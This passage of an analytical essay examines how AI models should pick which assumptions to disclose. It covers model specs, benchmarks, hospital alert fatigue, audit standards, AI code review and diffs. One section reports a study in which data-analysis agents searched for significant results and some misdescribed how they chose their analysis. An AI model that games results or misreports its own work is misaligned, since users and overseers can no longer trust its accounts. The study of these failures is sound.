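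|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Could a plausible event make it fail? | Would the plan have to change significantly? | Not covered |
| Directive 203 | Does it fill a key gap in the information? | Does the conclusion depend on it? | Analysts explain what follows if it is wrong |
| Pu and colleagues | Could an agent infer the detail? | Would the task fail without it? | Not covered |

The model's scores only help to select candidates. The actual test is to run agents several times on the shortened task and compare the *terminal states*, which record the checks that the finished work passed. Pu and colleagues then sort each case into one of four classes:

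- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds and ends in the same state.
- **New task:** every run fails in the same way, and a language model judges that the agents correctly completed a different task.

The researchers produced 233 shortened versions of tasks set in a simulated software company. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. These counts probably overstate how often a missing detail matters in ordinary use, because the pipeline can favour details with a high priority score. Even with every detail included, only 7 of the 33 original tasks had any fully successful run in three attempts across the models tested, so a failure after a detail was removed may have had another cause.

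Pu and colleagues tested five models on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents have to choose and use software tools. The results are easier to interpret because the researchers kept only tasks that three reference models could complete. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The models solved 87% to 100% of the complete tasks, 45% to 61% of those with one detail removed and 36% to 44% of those with two removed. The researchers had made half of the shortened tasks outcome-critical, so we can't infer much about everyday requests from the size of the drop. But when agents could ask a simulated user about the missing details, they solved 66% to 81% of the tasks with two details removed, which suggests that the missing details caused many of the failures.

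The "new task" class creates a problem for anyone using this method to choose what to disclose. Pu and colleagues give the example of shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users". The shortened request is complete, so agents that return every user have done nothing wrong, and the researchers drop the case. That makes sense in a benchmark about when to ask questions. But suppose that in the sales example the user means the fiscal quarter and every run chooses the calendar quarter. The tables would all be identical, and they would be a good answer to the request as worded but wrong for this user. LHAW would probably discard this case, even though it has the highest value in the sales example.

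A product team could avoid this by collecting common requests along with what the users turned out to want, running the assistant with and without each detail, and having people judge whether they would have noticed the difference. This takes many runs and cannot be done while a user waits, but it could show which kinds of detail, such as dates or definitions, are most often worth stating.

### What developers tell their models to state

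OpenAI's *Model Spec* and a similar document from Anthropic both give the model much of the choice about which assumptions to state. In February 2025, the *Model Spec* told the assistant to "make reasonable assumptions" about people's implicit goals and to interpret instructions accordingly. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed the separate rule about stating assumptions as a guideline, the Spec's weakest kind of instruction, which context alone can override.

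By October 2025, OpenAI had changed the first passage to say that the assistant should "consider plausible implicit goals". It had also replaced February's rule against pursuing goals in ways the instructions did not state or imply with a rule against ways they did not state or "logically dictate". Both changes leave an assistant less room to act on a guess about what the user would like.

When the user's intent is unclear, the October 2025 version calls for "a robust answer or a safe guess", with stated assumptions and questions as appropriate. A robust answer works under several readings of the request. In the sales example, the assistant could give totals for both quarters, which removes the need for the assumption but roughly doubles the table's size.

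For agents, OpenAI added that the user and the assistant should agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop. A good scope settles "the most consequential uncertainties" about what the user wants. It doesn't require the user to confirm trivial actions, because people who have to confirm everything may start to approve requests automatically. In the formula, trivial confirmations lower d for the important ones.

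In one of the Spec's examples, an assistant planning a business trip to London proposes nonstop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the reservations, then asks the user to approve the plan before it books anything. It writes "I'll assume" only about the nonstop flights, although the user's message did not mention a budget or a deadline either. The budget probably has the larger L, so it deserves that label more. The user does see the budget before the assistant spends any money, though.

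In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Like the separate sheet for the 14 rows, archiving makes a wrong guess easy to correct.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision was needed because models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and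 lets the person correct them.

Other examples in the same version seem to point the other way. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* summarises the new guidance on context as telling the model to use what it knows about the user "silently or naturally" where possible. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a marketing plan for a restaurant group. The model should use the names of the group's three restaurants from earlier conversations without asking which company the user means. The difference in u between the two cases can explain this. The user will notice if the restaurants' names are wrong because they appear in the plan, whereas a ranking of job offers does not show how much weight the model gave to predictable hours.

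The timing of a statement matters too. In an example thezvi quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation shows a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI approves of a reply that mentions the allergy before ordering and asks whether to add a note. It rejects a reply that ignores the allergy, and one that adds the note without asking and then reports that the dish will come without peanuts. That last reply tells the user what the model chose, but only after the restaurant has received the user's medical information. Only errors that the user can catch in time should count towards d. thezvi thinks the example is poorly chosen, since pad thai normally contains peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it.

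The October 2026 version also moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly tell the model to handle side effects differently. thezvi regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it makes little practical difference, given what users could already do.

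In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste hours, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue any work that does not depend on the answer.

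These documents set goals for behaviour, and the models do not always meet them. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow it.

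### When the assistant does not know p or L

An assistant that used the formula would have to invent its numbers, much as the sales example does. It rarely knows whether a table is for a board meeting or for the user's curiosity. Its estimate of p is doubtful too, since Goloburda and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence predicted bad answers less well when requests left out details. AssumptionMiner's severity label has the same weakness, because it is the model's own rating.

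Rough numbers may still be enough to rank assumptions. With everything else fixed, the quarter ranks above the deleted rows as long as its chance of being wrong is over about 4%, and above the refunds as long as that chance is over about 11%. An error that scales every loss by the same factor doesn't change the order. If the user is only curious and each loss falls to a fiftieth of its value, the three gross values become 0.58, 0.32 and 0.12 minutes, and the deleted rows are then barely worth the time it takes to read about them.

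A single figure for L can hide a rare but very large loss. An average of 240 minutes could mean that nearly every user loses about 240. It could also mean a 10% chance that the table goes into a published report and the user loses 2,000 minutes, and a 90% chance of losing about 44. The formula gives both cases the same value. A designer who worries more about the published report would have to give large losses more weight than the average does, as people do when they buy insurance.

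The assistant can sometimes measure part of the loss by trying the alternative. It can calculate the regional totals for both quarters in seconds and compare them. If they differ by less than 1%, the choice will not matter for most purposes. If the leading region changes, the assumption is a linchpin for anyone who wants to know which region sold the most. Trying the alternative helps less when the loss depends on events outside the file. For example, if two colleagues are named Chris, the assistant can't measure the harm of a misdirected email without sending one.

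### Assumptions that matter only together

The formula scores one assumption at a time, so it can miss a pair that is dangerous only in combination. Suppose the assistant removes a column of customers' phone numbers, assuming that nobody needs it, and saves over the original file, assuming that a backup exists. This does lasting harm only if both assumptions are wrong, because anyone who needs the column can restore it from a backup in a minute, and the lack of a backup doesn't matter if nobody needs the column. Scored separately, each assumption has an L of about a minute or less, so neither seems worth mentioning.

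If both assumptions are wrong, the user might need 600 minutes to collect the phone numbers again. With a 0.1 chance that somebody needs the column and an independent 0.2 chance that there is no backup, the chance of both is 0.02. If d is 0.7 and u is 0.1 for a statement that mentions both facts, its gross value is 0.02 × (0.7 − 0.1) × 600, or 7.2 minutes. This is higher than the value for the deleted rows in the sales example.

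Testing every combination of assumptions soon becomes impractical. Five assumptions make 10 pairs, but 100 make 4,950. A designer can concentrate on pairs in which one assumption safeguards another, as the backup does here. The LHAW results are only weak evidence about such pairs. Models solved fewer of the tasks with two details removed, but the comparison does not show which failures occurred only because both details were missing.

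Assumptions can also be linked because they share a source. The assistant guessed at both the quarter and the treatment of refunds because it had never seen the company's reporting rules. It could cover both in one sentence: "I don't have your reporting rules, so I used calendar quarters and net sales." The two gross values add up to 45 minutes, and the sentence takes little longer to read than one covering a single assumption. That total is somewhat too high if the losses overlap, because a user who has to redo the report for the right quarter can correct the refunds at the same time.

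### Choices about values

Some wrong assumptions waste no money and little time. A manager might ask an assistant to draw up a fair schedule of night shifts. The assistant could give everyone the same number of nights, or give fewer to people who have worked there longest. The manager may lose nothing under either schedule, but the staff care a great deal. If L counts only the user's losses, the formula gives this choice a value close to zero.

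A designer can extend L to cover everyone affected, but somebody still has to decide how much an unfair night shift counts against an hour of the manager's time. Reasonable people also disagree about seniority, so it is unclear what would make the assumption "wrong". One workable definition of p is the chance that the manager would choose differently after seeing the alternative.

The job offers raise a further difficulty, because estimating the harm of misjudging a person's values requires knowing those values. OpenAI's example avoids this estimate by requiring the model to show any priorities it has carried over from earlier conversations. That rule will sometimes produce a needless sentence, but it works even when the model's estimate of the harm is poor, which is likely for a choice as personal as a job. In a related passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that the model should not treat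 its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

Some assumptions are better avoided than surfaced. thezvi quotes another example, in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI approves a reply that gives the arguments of both supporters and critics, and rejects one slanted to suit the user's politics. Adding "I assumed you wanted a Democratic view" to the slanted reply would make the slant visible, but the user would still lack the other side's arguments.

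### Choices made after looking at the data

The formula works only if a user who reads about an assumption has a fair chance of spotting a mistake in it. The user doesn't have that chance when the problem is how the assistant made the choice. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies agents that analyse data for researchers. In one example, a researcher asks how a rise in the minimum wage affected employment. The agent looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger change among teenagers and reports that result.

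The report can describe the analysis of teenagers accurately and still mislead. Researchers usually judge such a result by its *p-value*, the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and often call it significant if the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The calculation is valid if the researcher chose the group beforehand, but generally not if the agent used the same data to choose the group and to test it, because one group will often look interesting by chance alone.

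Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test planned in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Asking for a compelling finding encouraged the agents to search for a significant result, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a user who specifies the analysis, and this source of error disappears if the prompt fixes the whole analysis.

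An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of what it found. The team's remedy uses this by resetting the agent and running it repeatedly on parts of the data. They then calculate λ, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the one first reported, divided by how often it chooses that analysis overall. If the results don't influence the choice, λ is 1.

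This ratio, λ, is enough because of Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a sound test gives a p-value of t or lower in a fraction t of datasets. Among the datasets for which the agent chose that test, the fraction is λ × t. If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 corresponds to 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction lowered the rate of false findings to about 5%. It requires many extra runs and assumes that how the agent chooses stabilizes as the amount of data grows.

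On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same analysis throughout. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Across the experiments, some agents strongly favoured analyses based on their results while claiming not to.

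"I analysed teenagers" therefore has a d barely higher than u, because nothing in it would make a reader suspicious. "I compared teenagers and adults, and only teenagers showed an effect" is more useful, since it shows that the agent chose teenagers after seeing the results. An agent's account of its search may be inaccurate, so a record of the analyses it ran is better evidence.

The same thing can happen with the sales spreadsheet. If the user asks whether an advertising campaign worked, the assistant might calculate the change in sales by both calendar and fiscal quarters and report only the result that shows an increase. A note reading "calendar quarters" would be true, and the user would have no reason to object to it.

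## How many to show, and what to do with the rest

The estimates for the sales table apply to a statement read on its own. In a longer list, the user gives each statement less attention, so each is less likely to reveal an error.

### What each item takes from the others

Three of the assumptions in the sales table matter: the calendar quarter, the subtraction of refunds and the 14 deleted rows. Stating them has a combined gross value of 51 minutes. Suppose the assistant also states 12 trivial assumptions, such as the rounding, the order of the regions and the date format. Suppose too that each of these lowers *d*, the chance of catching an error in a stated assumption, by 0.03 for the three that matter. Together they lower it by 0.36:

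| Assumption | d, list of 3 | Gross value (minutes) | d, list of 15 | Gross value (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter | 0.80 | 28.8 | 0.44 | 11.5 |
| Net of refunds | 0.70 | 16.2 | 0.34 | 6.5 |
| 14 deleted rows | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Total | | 51.0 | | 19.7 |

The user loses about 31 minutes of expected benefit, although the 12 extra items take only 1.2 minutes to read. The rate of 0.03 is invented. At a tenth of that rate, the expected benefit would still be about 48 minutes. About 20 trivial items would cancel the whole benefit at the full rate.

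By the same arithmetic, an item that would be worth stating alone can be worth leaving off a list. When the assistant reported the totals in euros, mentioning the currency had a gross value of 2.4 minutes. Adding it as a fourth item on this list would reduce the value of the other three by 2.6 minutes, so the assistant should leave it out. If the other items were trivial, they would have almost no value to lose, and the currency would be worth including.

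Attention may not fall this steadily. A reader who starts at the top and stops when bored misses only the items at the bottom, and the assistant can make that less harmful by putting the quarter first. Sorting doesn't help a reader who sees 15 lines and skips them all, or one who has learned from earlier lists that the notes are rarely useful. Hospitals have studied the last kind of reader for years.

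### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes a drug that could interact badly with one the patient already takes, the hospital's ordering software can interrupt with an alert. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert and continue. In a systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), the override rate for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 56.3% to 95.6%.

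Showing only the serious alerts does not necessarily lower the rate at which doctors override them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers two years at UZ Leuven, a Belgian hospital, and counts only alerts classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409. At a hospital in Medina, doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2023). Doctors overrode about 60% of 24,849 alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), a study of primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Those practices used a set of alerts with most of the clinically unimportant ones screened out.

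The lower rate there is consistent with irrelevant alerts wearing down attention, but the three places also differ in their patients, drugs and software. Leuven's very severe alerts appeared only about nine times per thousand prescriptions, so their number is unlikely to explain all the overrides, though doctors may have seen other kinds of alert as well. One combination of two types of anti-clotting drug produced 44% of the alerts, and doctors overrode 92.4% of those. A warning can be severe in general but not apply to most of the patients who trigger it.

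*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) made a closer comparison, between two teaching hospitals that used the same list of interactions. One sorted them into tiers: the most dangerous combinations blocked the order, the middle tier interrupted the doctor, and the mildest appeared as information only. The other hospital interrupted the doctor in the same way for all of them. Doctors accepted 29% of the middle-tier alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most dangerous combinations the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% reflects the block. The study did not assign doctors at random, so local habits may account for part of the difference.

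Other hospitals have made alerts harder to dismiss. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a system at Hokkaido University Hospital that required a password to override an alert. An assistant could similarly make users tick a box beside each assumption, but they would then spend longer on every item, including those the assistant got right.

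An override does not always mean the doctor ignored the alert. In the Harvard practices, researchers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate, even though they sampled only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Many of them may have used the alert while overriding it, though some may have picked whichever reason let them continue. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides in the Harvard sample, 34 put patients at increased risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal.

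A user who reads "net of refunds" and carries on is much like the doctor who overrides an alert, and is often right to continue. A product team therefore can't judge its disclosures by how often users change something. The hospital evidence applies most to assistants that show the same people similar notes every day, because repetition teaches readers what to expect. It applies less to an occasional note above a table, which doesn't interrupt anyone. The override rates also don't show how much attention each added alert takes from the others, so they can't replace the invented 0.03.

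### Code-checking tools at Google

Google has set a numerical limit on the unhelpful warnings its developers should have to tolerate from *static analysis* tools, which look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) defines an *effective false positive* as a warning that a developer sees but takes no positive action on. This includes correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand, but excludes mistaken ones that lead the developer to improve the code.

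At Google, warnings shown during code review must have an effective false positive rate below 10%, and checks that stop a program from compiling must have a rate of zero. Developers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If the rate of "Not useful" clicks for a check rises above 10%, Google switches the check off until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and warnings received about 250 "Not useful" clicks.

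Google had already learned that a warning can be correct and still not be worth reading. In May 2009, hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 and fixed 640, or 16%. Many of the warnings described real bugs, but a large share of those were too minor to fix. Google also tried posting the tool's warnings in code reviews but stopped in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

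The people who built the tools wrote this account, and it has no comparison group, so it doesn't establish that 10% is the best limit. The limit also can't be applied to assumptions without changes. In the sales example, the calendar quarter is right 80% of the time, and most users who read about it would rightly do nothing. Google's definition would count at least 80% of those statements as false positives, even though the quarter is the most valuable item on the list. A "Not useful" button is a better model to follow, because a user can leave a correct assumption alone and still be glad to know about it.

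Google's experience with wording is easier to apply. One check warned developers who gave a text-formatting function more values than it could use. About once a week, somebody reported the warning as a mistake, but each time it was correct, because the developer had used a kind of placeholder the function didn't accept. The team added to the message that the function accepts only one kind, and the reports stopped. An assumption stated as "Net basis applied" could fail in the same way with a user who would have understood "I subtracted refunds".

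### Materiality and key audit matters

Company accounts contain far more detail than most readers want, and accounting standards treat burying an important fact as comparable to leaving it out. In October 2018, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards companies in many countries follow, revised its definition of *material* information. Information is now material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence" decisions that the main users of the accounts make based on them. FM magazine's *IASB clarifies definition of 'material'* reports that the old definition covered omissions and misstatements that could influence users' decisions "individually or collectively".

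The IASB's *Definition of Material* (2018) explains the changes. Some people the Board consulted feared that "could influence" required too much, because almost anything could influence somebody. Some also wanted the definition to explain why including immaterial information is unhelpful. The Board added "obscuring" because hiding a material fact can affect readers much as omitting it does.

Critics replied that obscuring has to do with how a company presents information and doesn't affect whether the information is material. They also said the draft gave too little guidance on how much immaterial detail it takes to obscure something. The Board kept the word "obscuring", defined it more clearly and added examples. It refused a request to raise the threshold from "could" to "would".

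By this standard, an assistant that buries the choice of quarter among a dozen notes on formatting has arguably failed to disclose it. A designer can adopt that principle without knowing how fast attention falls as a list grows, though the definition doesn't set a maximum number of items. A company has to guess what thousands of readers need, but an assistant has the advantage of usually serving one user, and it may know what the table is for.

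Auditors also have to be selective. International Standard on Auditing 701 requires a listed company's audit report to describe the *key audit matters*, the most significant matters in that year's audit. The auditor starts with the issues already raised with the company's board or audit committee, narrows them to those that needed significant attention, and picks the most significant. The report then explains why each one mattered and how the auditor dealt with it. The standard sets no maximum, but its guidance warns that a long list may defeat the purpose of singling out the most significant matters.

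Studies disagree about how much readers gain from this. In *The Informational Value of Key Audit Matters in the Auditor's Report* (2018), Sirois, Bédard and Bera tracked readers' eye movements. Readers went sooner to the notes that a key audit matter referred to and gave them relatively more attention. When a report contained several key audit matters, readers gave less attention to the rest of the accounts.

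In *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) studied British companies after a similar requirement took effect in 2013 and found no sign that the auditors' disclosures gave investors new information. Investors already knew about most of the risks from earlier company disclosures. The two findings are compatible, since a pointer can direct a reader's attention without adding facts. The null result is less discouraging for assistants, because a user often has no other way to learn that the assistant subtracted refunds.

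A selected item can still be useless if it is boilerplate that would fit almost any case. For this reason, the guidance in the auditing standard encourages auditors to tie each matter to the company's own circumstances. An assistant's equivalent of boilerplate is "These figures are based on the data provided", which could accompany any table.

### Filters in AI code review

Many thousands of times a day, AI code reviewers choose which findings to show people. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team reviews the code for Anthropic's coding agent, about 90% of which is written by Claude. It treats human time and attention as the scarce resource. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the findings that pass by severity.

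The Japanese outlet @IT gives more of the rules in its summary of the post. A finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree on it, and the system drops findings that concern only style or tidying. Each remaining comment carries one of three labels: "Important", "Nit" for a minor point, or "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change did not introduce. To measure noise, the team sorts comments by whether people fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, explained that the behaviour was intentional, or decided that the problem didn't matter. For comments about assumptions, hearing that the behaviour was intentional would often be a success, because a user who confirms a choice has seen it.

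Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These results can't be attributed to the filter alone, because the process also includes automated tests, a separate security review and a gradual release to users.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes two ways GitHub filters the findings of its Copilot reviewer. In the Lite tier, four AI reviewers examine a change, and the system publishes the findings that enough of them report. In the Balanced tier, three reviewers look for problems and a fourth checks their findings, sometimes by opening files outside the change. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing. Another file showed that the app already handled missing products, which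 gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

GitHub estimated that the Lite tier caught 57% of issues and the Balanced tier 61%, and each left just over one finding per review. Balanced had a median price of $1.18 per review, about six times Lite's. Three quarters of Balanced's comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of any tier. The other quarter would probably exceed Google's 10% limit on false findings, though the two companies define a false finding differently.

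Voting can discard a finding that only one reviewer was good enough to make. Suppose each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing an assumption. At least one will notice it 76% of the time, but two or more will only 35% of the time. Requiring two votes would therefore lose more than half of what the group finds. This could be especially harmful for assumptions, because the user may also overlook one that most reviewers miss.

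The reviewers may also make the same mistakes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) objects that every voter in Anthropic's process is the same model, so the voters share blind spots. The blogger found 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model reported a serious bug that Claude then accepted as real. paddo acknowledges that these numbers are rough. One large change supplied 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

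These filters work only partly for assumptions. Reviewers voting on a bug can usually check it against the code, but whether to mention the calendar-quarter assumption depends on what the user would want to know, and four copies of a model have no more evidence about that than one. Which categories to drop also depends on the task. Assumptions about style, such as the order of the regions, can be dropped for a sales table, but style may be what the user cares about most in a letter of condolence.

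### Choosing a rule

A designer can limit the number of items, show everything above a certain value, group items, or put a short list above a complete log. The table applies each rule to the 15 assumptions in the sales example and subtracts the reading time. It assumes that the assistant valued every item correctly and that any additional line takes as much attention as a trivial item.

| What the user sees | Net value (minutes) |
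|---|---|
| All 15 items | 18.2 |
| At most three items | 50.7 |
| Every item worth more than 2.7 minutes | 50.7 |
| Three items and one line covering the other 12 | 48.0 |
| Three items and a link to a log of all 15 | 48.0, plus whatever the log adds |

**A fixed maximum** is easy to build, and users soon learn how much to expect. It works badly for tasks where the number of things worth saying varies. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's reviewer averaged 7.5 findings on large changes and 0.5 on small ones. A maximum of three would cut most of the findings on large changes, and a model might treat it as a target and pad its reviews of small ones. One remedy is to cap only the minor findings. A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a public version of the reviewer, limits each review to five minor findings ("nits"),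 with the rest reported as a count, and doesn't cap important ones.

**A threshold** adapts to the size of the task. The one in the table comes from the 2.6 minutes that a fourth item would take from the other three, plus the time needed to read it. It would be lower if less were at stake in the other items. But a threshold requires reasonable estimates of the loss and the chance of error, which the assistant often lacks. If it overestimates both for everything, the list gets too long, so a threshold works better combined with a maximum number of items.

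**Grouping** replaces 12 lines with one, such as "I kept the file's existing formats for dates, names and currency". The user reads a single line and still learns what sort of choices the assistant made. But grouping unlike choices can hide an important one. "I cleaned the data" could cover both trimming stray spaces, which is harmless, and deleting 14 orders. The IASB lists inappropriately combining dissimilar items as an example of obscuring information. A safe group contains only choices that the user would probably accept or reject together.

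A **layered display** puts a short list over a full log, so the user sees the most important items first and can open the rest. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, puts comments beside the relevant lines of code, each with a section of reasoning that the developer can expand, and a "Details" link leads to a table of every finding in order of severity. For the sales table, the assistant could state the three assumptions and add "12 minor choices", linked to the log. Users would then know how much the assistant has left out, which may reassure those who are uneasy about a very short list.

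The log does little to make up for leaving an item off the short list. If the assistant wrongly puts the choice of quarter in the log, and one user in twenty opens it, the gross value of stating that choice falls from 28.8 minutes to 1.4. The log is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the totals don't match the finance department's, for example, the user has a reason to open the log and may find the cause in seconds.

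A log also prevents the assistant from revealing its assumptions a few at a time. The Claude Code team had a similar problem with code review, when one change to an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. @IT reports that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was finding a few more old bugs each time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of changes that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. An assistant that revealed three new assumptions after every correction would put its user through the same process.

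### The objection to a hidden log

A log lets a company claim that it disclosed an assumption even when it had good reason to expect that nobody would read it. In 2006, in its first attempt to use the bug-finding tool FindBugs, Google checked its whole codebase every night and put the findings on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but engineers seldom looked at the dashboard because it was outside their usual work. Google's developers also ignored compiler warnings that were shown to them directly, so one team turned its new checks into errors that stopped the build. If engineers whose job includes fixing bugs ignored a list of bugs, someone who wanted a sales table is unlikely to read a list of formatting choices.

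The best reply is to count an assumption as disclosed only if it appears where users normally look, and to treat the log as a record for people who need to check the work later. This follows the IASB's reasoning that a fact readers are unlikely to find affects them much as a missing one does. A company that adopts this rule can't answer a complaint about the wrong quarter by pointing to line 9 of the log.

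The log then also helps the team check how the assistant selects which assumptions to show. Without one, a user who discovers the wrong quarter can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the choice or noticed it and decided not to mention it. The first failure calls for a better way of finding assumptions, and the second for a better way of ranking them. The Claude Code team collects code changes that caused incidents or had to be reversed, and runs its reviewer against them every day. A team that builds an assistant could do the same with every logged assumption that a user later had to correct.

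This reply holds only if a company is willing to count such cases against itself and the log is complete. If a model uses one of two kinds of quarter without detecting that there was a choice, the choice will be missing from both the short list and the log.

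## Diffs and change logs

An ordinary program computes a diff by comparing two versions of a file, so a diff doesn't depend on what the assistant noticed, the way a log written by the assistant does.

### How to read a diff

A diff program looks for the longest series of lines that appear in the same order in both versions. It treats any other line in the old version as deleted and any other line in the new version as added. An altered line therefore appears twice, in its old form and in its new form.

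Suppose the sales spreadsheet already contains a formula for total sales, and the assistant alters it to subtract refunds. It also deletes the 14 rows that look like duplicates. With the file saved as text, part of the diff might look like this:

```
--- sales (before)
+++ sales (after)
@@ -211,3 +211,2 @@
 14 Aug, Ortiz, West, 120.00
-14 Aug, Ortiz, West, 120.00
 15 Aug, Chen, North, 75.50
@@ -640 +626 @@
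-Total sales: =SUM(Amount)
+Total sales: =SUM(Amount)-SUM(Refunds)
```

The top two lines name the versions. A line that begins with @@ gives a position, and the first one shows that three lines starting at line 211 have become two. A minus sign marks a deleted line, a plus sign marks an added one, and unmarked lines are unchanged context. The full diff would show 13 more deleted rows. The formula moved from line 640 to line 626 because 14 rows above it were deleted.

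A diff is valuable because the assistant can't leave a change out of it, and assistants sometimes damage files without detecting the damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Newer models may do better, but an assistant can't report a garbled table it hasn't detected, whereas a diff shows the garbled lines. A diff covers only the files being compared, so it wouldn't show that the assistant had also emailed the totals to a colleague.

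### What a diff leaves out

A diff doesn't show why anything changed. The user can see from the diff above that a row was deleted, but not that the assistant thought it was a duplicate, or that the assistant could have kept the row and marked it.

A diff does not single out assumptions that change no existing line. The table of regional totals is new, so the diff marks every line of it as added and does not highlight the choice of July to September. By the earlier estimates, that choice is worth more to state than the refunds and the deleted rows combined, but the diff can highlight only those two. When the assistant writes a whole report or program from scratch, every line is marked as added, so the diff highlights none of the assumptions.

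A diff also leaves out the parts of a project that the assistant could have used but didn't. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 of people's comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something that already existed outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many references. In one case, an agent had revised the documentation on evaluating tables of data, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function, which was defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Someone who knew only the diff could not have made that suggestion. Such comments were more common in larger projects, whether the pull request came from an agent or a person.

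### Order and size

Diff tools list changes by location rather than importance. In the sales file, the altered formula comes after 14 deleted rows because it sits further down. GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, lists changed files alphabetically.

This order can affect what reviewers find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug was a condition that missed a borderline case. When its file came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. Position made no significant difference for the other bug, a missing command in a list of shipping rates. Most participants thought position had not affected them,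 even for the borderline case.

Reviewers also pay less attention to each file as a change grows. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to twelve cuts the odds by about 60%.

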